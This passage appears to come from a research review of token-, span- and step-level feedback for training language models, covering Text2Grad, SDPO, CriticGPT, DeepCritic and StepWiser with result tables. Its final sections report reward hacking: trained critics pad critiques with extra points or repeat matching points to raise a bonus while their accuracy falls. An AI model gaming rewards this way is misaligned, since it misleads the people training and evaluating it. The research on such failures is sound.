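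Omissions are harder to handle. In one sample critique, the complaint is that a summary leaves out a writer's worry about rejection, but the spans marked as bad are "first time author" and "finding a good editor". GPT-4o's instructions let it mark phrases that more important content could replace. Penalising such phrases may make room for the missing worry, but it doesn't train the model to write about it.

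The table shows results for summaries of Reddit posts. ROUGE-L measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a human-written one.

| Reward | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 0.195 |
| One score per summary | 0.262 |
| Labels on sentences or clauses | 0.254 |
| Labels on about 70% of single tokens | 0.196 |
| Spans, without a written critique first | 0.275 |
| Spans, with a written critique first (Text2Grad) | 0.291 |
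| Spans from human feedback | 0.286 |
| Spans, with full reward only for nouns and verbs | 0.237 |
| Spans, with rewards that shrink from the first token to the last | 0.253 |

Labelling most tokens was hardly better than using no reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues found that many of these labels fell on verbs and function words, which added noise. Changing only how the reward was spread within a span made span feedback perform worse than a single score per summary.

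The written critique also made a large difference. On four programming tests, Text2Grad averaged 66.1% with critiques and 59.2% without them, while ordinary PPO averaged 62.5%. On AlpacaEval, the figures were 34.7%, 28.6% and 32.4%. Without critiques, span rewards did worse than PPO's single score per response on both tasks. Writing the critique first presumably helps GPT-4o choose better spans, so these results are better evidence about the quality of the labels than about their size.

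The reward model is also unreliable on general questions. GPT-4o had marked only 46% of the tokens that the reward model marked as bad, and the reward model found only 22% of the tokens that GPT-4o had marked as bad. On code, these figures were 84% and 71%.

The ordinary PPO runs used a reward model trained on preferences between whole responses, so they differed from Text2Grad in both the reward model and the unit of feedback. A cleaner test of the unit would add up Text2Grad's token rewards and give the total as a single reward at the end of each response.

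### Does a token reward count three times as much?

Wang and colleagues argue that token rewards are nearly three times as effective as an end reward for assigning credit early in a response. Their calculation compares two responses whose rewards differ by d at token k, which comes 20 tokens before the final token T. For any token t up to and including k, the difference in advantage is:

- with the reward at token k: (γλ)^(k−t) × d
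- with the same reward at the end: (γλ)^(T−t) × d

If γλ is 0.95, the first is 0.95^(−20) = 2.8 times the second.

This assumes that PPO's own critic, a value model that writes no comments, has the same expectations in every case. A trained value model can lower its estimate as soon as "1899" appears, without waiting for the final score. Suppose the error costs one point, the value model expected no penalty beforehand, and γ is 1:

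| Where the penalty falls | Value model | Surprise at the date | Surprise at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the date | Accurate | −1 | 0 |
| At the end | Same estimate throughout | 0 | −1 |
| At the end | Accurate | −1 | 0 |

With an accurate value model, the two placements produce the same surprises and therefore the same advantages, so the threefold difference disappears. If γ is below 1, a ratio of γ^(−20) remains, which is 1.2 when γ is 0.99 and reaches 2.8 only when γ is 0.95 and λ is 1.

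The factor of 2.8 therefore applies when the value model hasn't yet learned to recognise the error, which is most likely early in training. Even then, the harmless tokens before the error get the same extra weight as the error itself, so the factor measures the size of the signal, not how precisely it targets the error. In the summary experiment, Text2Grad converged 22% faster than ordinary PPO, though the two runs also used different reward models.

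### A new target at every token

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use feedback without tying it to a span. Their method, SDPO, has the model write an answer and then adds the feedback to the prompt. The same model, now with the feedback, recalculates the probability of each token in the original answer. It doesn't write a new one. Each token's advantage is the change in its log-probability:

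advantage = log [P(token | question, feedback, earlier tokens) / P(token | question, earlier tokens)]

Suppose the comment on the Eiffel Tower answer is "The opening date is ten years too late", and the probabilities change like this:

| Possible token | Without the comment | With the comment | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "wrought" after "made of" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| "1899" after "opened in" | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.0 |
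| "1889" after "opened in" | 0.30 | 0.90 | +1.1 |

The comment quotes nothing, but the wrong date gets a penalty and the right date gets a reward, even though the model never wrote the right one. An ordinary policy gradient would only make "1899" less likely. The words after the wrong date should get little penalty, because the model with the feedback scores them after the same preceding text, and nothing in the feedback should make them less likely.

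Training moves the probabilities the model assigns without the feedback towards those it assigns with the feedback. Hübotter and colleagues call the model with the feedback the self-teacher. The self-teacher has to change slowly. When it was always the latest copy of the model, training eventually diverged, and the best accuracy on programming problems was 36.1%, compared with 50.6% for the best slow-changing self-teacher.

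They then varied the unit of credit while keeping the feedback the same. On recent programming contest problems, they compared three versions of SDPO:

- The main version computes advantages for the 100 likeliest tokens at each position.
- The token version does so only for the likeliest token at each position.
- The response version averages the advantages of all the tokens that the model wrote, and gives every token that average.

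Accuracy was highest with the main version and lowest with the response version, which still clearly beat GRPO. In the full comparison, the main version reached 48.8% and GRPO 41.2%. The feedback therefore helped even without finer credit assignment, which increased the gain.

This comparison is one of the better tests of the unit of feedback, because all three versions get their credit from the same self-teacher. But the response version changes more than the unit, because averaging the advantages over the whole response also weakens the signal. If three bad tokens in a 500-token answer have advantages of −3 and the rest are at zero, the average is −0.018. The main version and the token version both assign credit at every token and differ only in how many alternatives they consider.

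Much of the gain also depends on something other than comments. For failed attempts, the self-teacher's prompt can include the error messages from the tests and a correct solution that the model wrote in another attempt. The accuracies below are from the first 60 training steps:

| Feedback | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Test output | 39.9% |
| Correct solution | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the original attempt | 44.5% |

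Including the original attempt biased the self-teacher towards repeating it. *MulFeRL* (2026) includes the original attempt when it runs SDPO as a baseline with written comments from GPT-4o, so it may understate what SDPO can do.

SDPO also depends on the model's ability to use feedback. Its advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and it did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

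### Shorter reasoning

Hübotter and colleagues also tested SDPO on science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was a correct solution from the same batch. After five hours of training, SDPO was more accurate than GRPO in seven of ten comparisons, and its responses were on average less than a third as long. On one chemistry question, the SDPO-trained model chose the right answer in 764 tokens, while the GRPO-trained model wrote 5,549 tokens, including "Wait" 25 times, and chose the wrong one.

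They suggest that token-level credit explains the difference. But a self-teacher that is given the solution has little need for words like "Wait" and "Hmm", so it will probably assign them low probabilities whatever the unit of feedback. If so, training could also discourage useful doubt. Comparing response lengths between the main version and the response version would help separate these explanations.

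### Learning by writing critiques

Critique fine-tuning, which Yubo Wang, Xiang Yue and Wenhu Chen proposed in 2025, aims to improve a model's answers by teaching it to write critiques. The model sees a question and a possibly faulty answer, and learns to reproduce GPT-4o's critique of that answer. Wang and colleagues reported gains of 4 to 10 points on mathematics tests over fine-tuning on answers alone.

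The model is trained to produce every token of the critique, while the tokens of the faulty answer get neither reward nor penalty. The model can still learn the right date from a comment about a wrong one, but only because it learns to write the comment. The gain over ordinary fine-tuning therefore doesn't measure the effect of a smaller unit of feedback.

After critique fine-tuning, the model answers new questions without a critique. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) also studies feedback that is available during training but not when the model is in use, and reports better answers in reasoning, mathematics and writing. Human comments are usually limited to training in this way, whereas error messages are often available during use too.

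### Comments tied to code

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early trained critic from OpenAI that is a GPT-4 model. CriticGPT reads a question and a piece of code, and writes comments that each refer to a quoted section of the code.

To create training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code and described them, then rated critiques of the altered code. A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings, and CriticGPT was trained with PPO on the reward model's scores. Each comment in a critique addressed a small part of the code, but the whole critique received a single reward.

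Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors. Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs, but also contained more trivial complaints and invented problems. Reinforcement learning made the critic more cautious and more of its claims correct, but its critiques of naturally occurring bugs could be less complete than ChatGPT's.

McAleese and colleagues adjusted this balance after training. They generated 28 critiques of each answer and chose the one with the highest value of:

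reward model's score + bonus × number of quoted sections

With a bonus of 0.2, for example, an extra comment makes a critique more likely to win unless the comment lowers the reward model's score by more than 0.2. The bonus only affects the choice among finished critiques, so the critic doesn't learn from it. Using the bonus in training would encourage the critic to pad its critiques. The standard setting produced four quoted sections on average.

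The best balance between catching real problems and inventing false ones is still unknown for critiques used to train other models. McAleese and colleagues didn't use these critiques to help train an answering model, because comparing balances would have required a separate round of data collection and training for each one. When people edited CriticGPT's critiques, the results contained fewer invented problems than critiques from CriticGPT alone.

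### Critics that work step by step

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCritic*, found that models asked to review a whole mathematical solution in one pass often wrote very brief comments about each step. They therefore asked a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to examine one step at a time, and then to check its own comment or approach the step differently. In the data they kept, the model wrongly accepted 565 of 4,100 faulty steps in its first comment and corrected itself in the second.

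A 7-billion-parameter model learned to write such critiques from about 4,500 examples, which raised its average F1 score for finding the first error from 34.1 to 54.1. Reinforcement learning with human step labels raised the score to 67.1. The critic received a reward of 1 if its final judgement named the right step, or correctly found no errors, and 0 otherwise. The reward did not depend on whether the comments were sound, so the critic could earn it by naming the right step for a bad reason.

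The critiques did help other models revise their work. When Qwen2.5-7B revised the solutions that the critic rejected, its accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 74.0% to 77.2%. With an untrained critic of the same size, it fell to 72.2%.

*StepWiser* instead rewards its critic at each step, giving 1 when its judgement matches a label based on 16 sampled completions. Removing the written reasoning before each judgement lowered a 7-billion-parameter critic's score on ProcessBench from 60.5 to 47.9. A 1.5-billion-parameter critic's score fell only from 36.2 to 34.3, so larger models seem to benefit more from explaining their judgements.

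The definition of a good step also affected the larger critic's score, even though the unit of feedback stayed the same. The critic scored 53.8 when a step counted as correct if any completion from it succeeded. It scored 60.5 or 61.9, depending on the formula, when labels were based partly on how the step changed the chance of success.

*StepWiser* also tested larger steps. Blank lines often separate an explanation from its equation, so it trained the model that writes the solutions to group its reasoning into self-contained chunks. This reduced the average number of steps from 9.6 to 6.0 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The table shows how well critics trained on each kind of step did on ProcessBench.

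| Critic and labels | Split at blank lines | Self-contained chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only, any success | 27.5 | 27.2 |
| Verdict only, change in success | 23.9 | 24.1 |
| Written reasoning and reinforcement learning, any success | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| Written reasoning and reinforcement learning, change in success | 31.0 | 36.2 |

Larger steps improved the critics that explained their judgements but made almost no difference to those that didn't. A complete argument may give a critic more to reason about than an isolated equation. Larger and smaller steps also have different sampled labels, so the labels may account for some of the gain.

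Neither study provides a clean comparison with critiques of whole solutions. *StepWiser*'s best critic scored 61.9, while RL-TANGO, a critic of similar size, scored 43.9. RL-TANGO comments on steps but learns only from whether its final verdict is right. Another team trained it with a different recipe, so the gap can't be attributed to step-level rewards alone.

### Padding a critique

A critique can also be divided into units, since it consists of separate points. If each point that matches a real fault earns a reward and wrong points carry no penalty, a critic can increase its reward by adding points, just as a model can by adding reasoning steps. If the only incentive is a penalty for false points, the critic is safest writing nothing.

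*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from Text2Grad's) reports the first problem in training critics to compare two answers. Training usually rewards these critics for choosing the better answer, but a guess is right half the time. Even when Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly, its critique was flawed in 26% of cases, judged by similarity to a human critique. For a 7-billion-parameter critic, the figure was 44%.

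They therefore added a bonus for critiques that made the same points as a human's. Another model extracts the points and counts the matches. Here, recall is the share of the human's points that the critic also makes, and precision is the share of the critic's points that match. Suppose the human made three points:

| Critique | Points | Matches | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
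| Original | 6 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Six new points, one of which matches | 12 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| One matching point repeated four more times | 10 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

When recall determined the reward, the critic learned to make far too many points, because adding a point can raise recall but never lower it. Its training reward rose while its performance on benchmarks fell. Recall had looked like the best measure before training. In a test on 49 labelled critiques with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, recall over all the human's points identified good critiques with 94% accuracy, compared with 86% for F1. A measure that works well on existing critiques can still be easy to exploit when it is used to train a critic.

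Wang and colleagues then switched to F1 and counted only the main points, ignoring trivial complaints. The final reward is:

- −1 if the format is invalid
- 0 if the critic chooses the wrong answer
- 1 if it chooses the right answer
- 1 plus a bonus if it chooses the right answer and F1 is above 0.5

In long training runs, the critic learned to repeat the same points. Its critiques became very long and the bonus kept rising, while its choices became less accurate. The table shows how repetition can raise the bonus if the judge counts each repeated point as another match. The wrong points become a smaller share of the total, much as they do when irrelevant facts are added under rewards for claim precision. Dropping the four wrong points from the original critique would raise F1 further, to 0.80, but the repetitive critique and the corrected one both pass the threshold of 0.5 and earn the same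 bonus. Wang and colleagues changed the judge's instructions to check for repetition first.

The bonus still improved the critic's choices. The 7-billion-parameter critic averaged 61.6% on seven benchmarks without the bonus, and its seven scores with the bonus average 63.4%, though the paper gives 64.8%. A model trained with this critic also gave better and shorter answers than one whose critic had trained only on its choices, winning 52.3% of comparisons and losing 39.4%.
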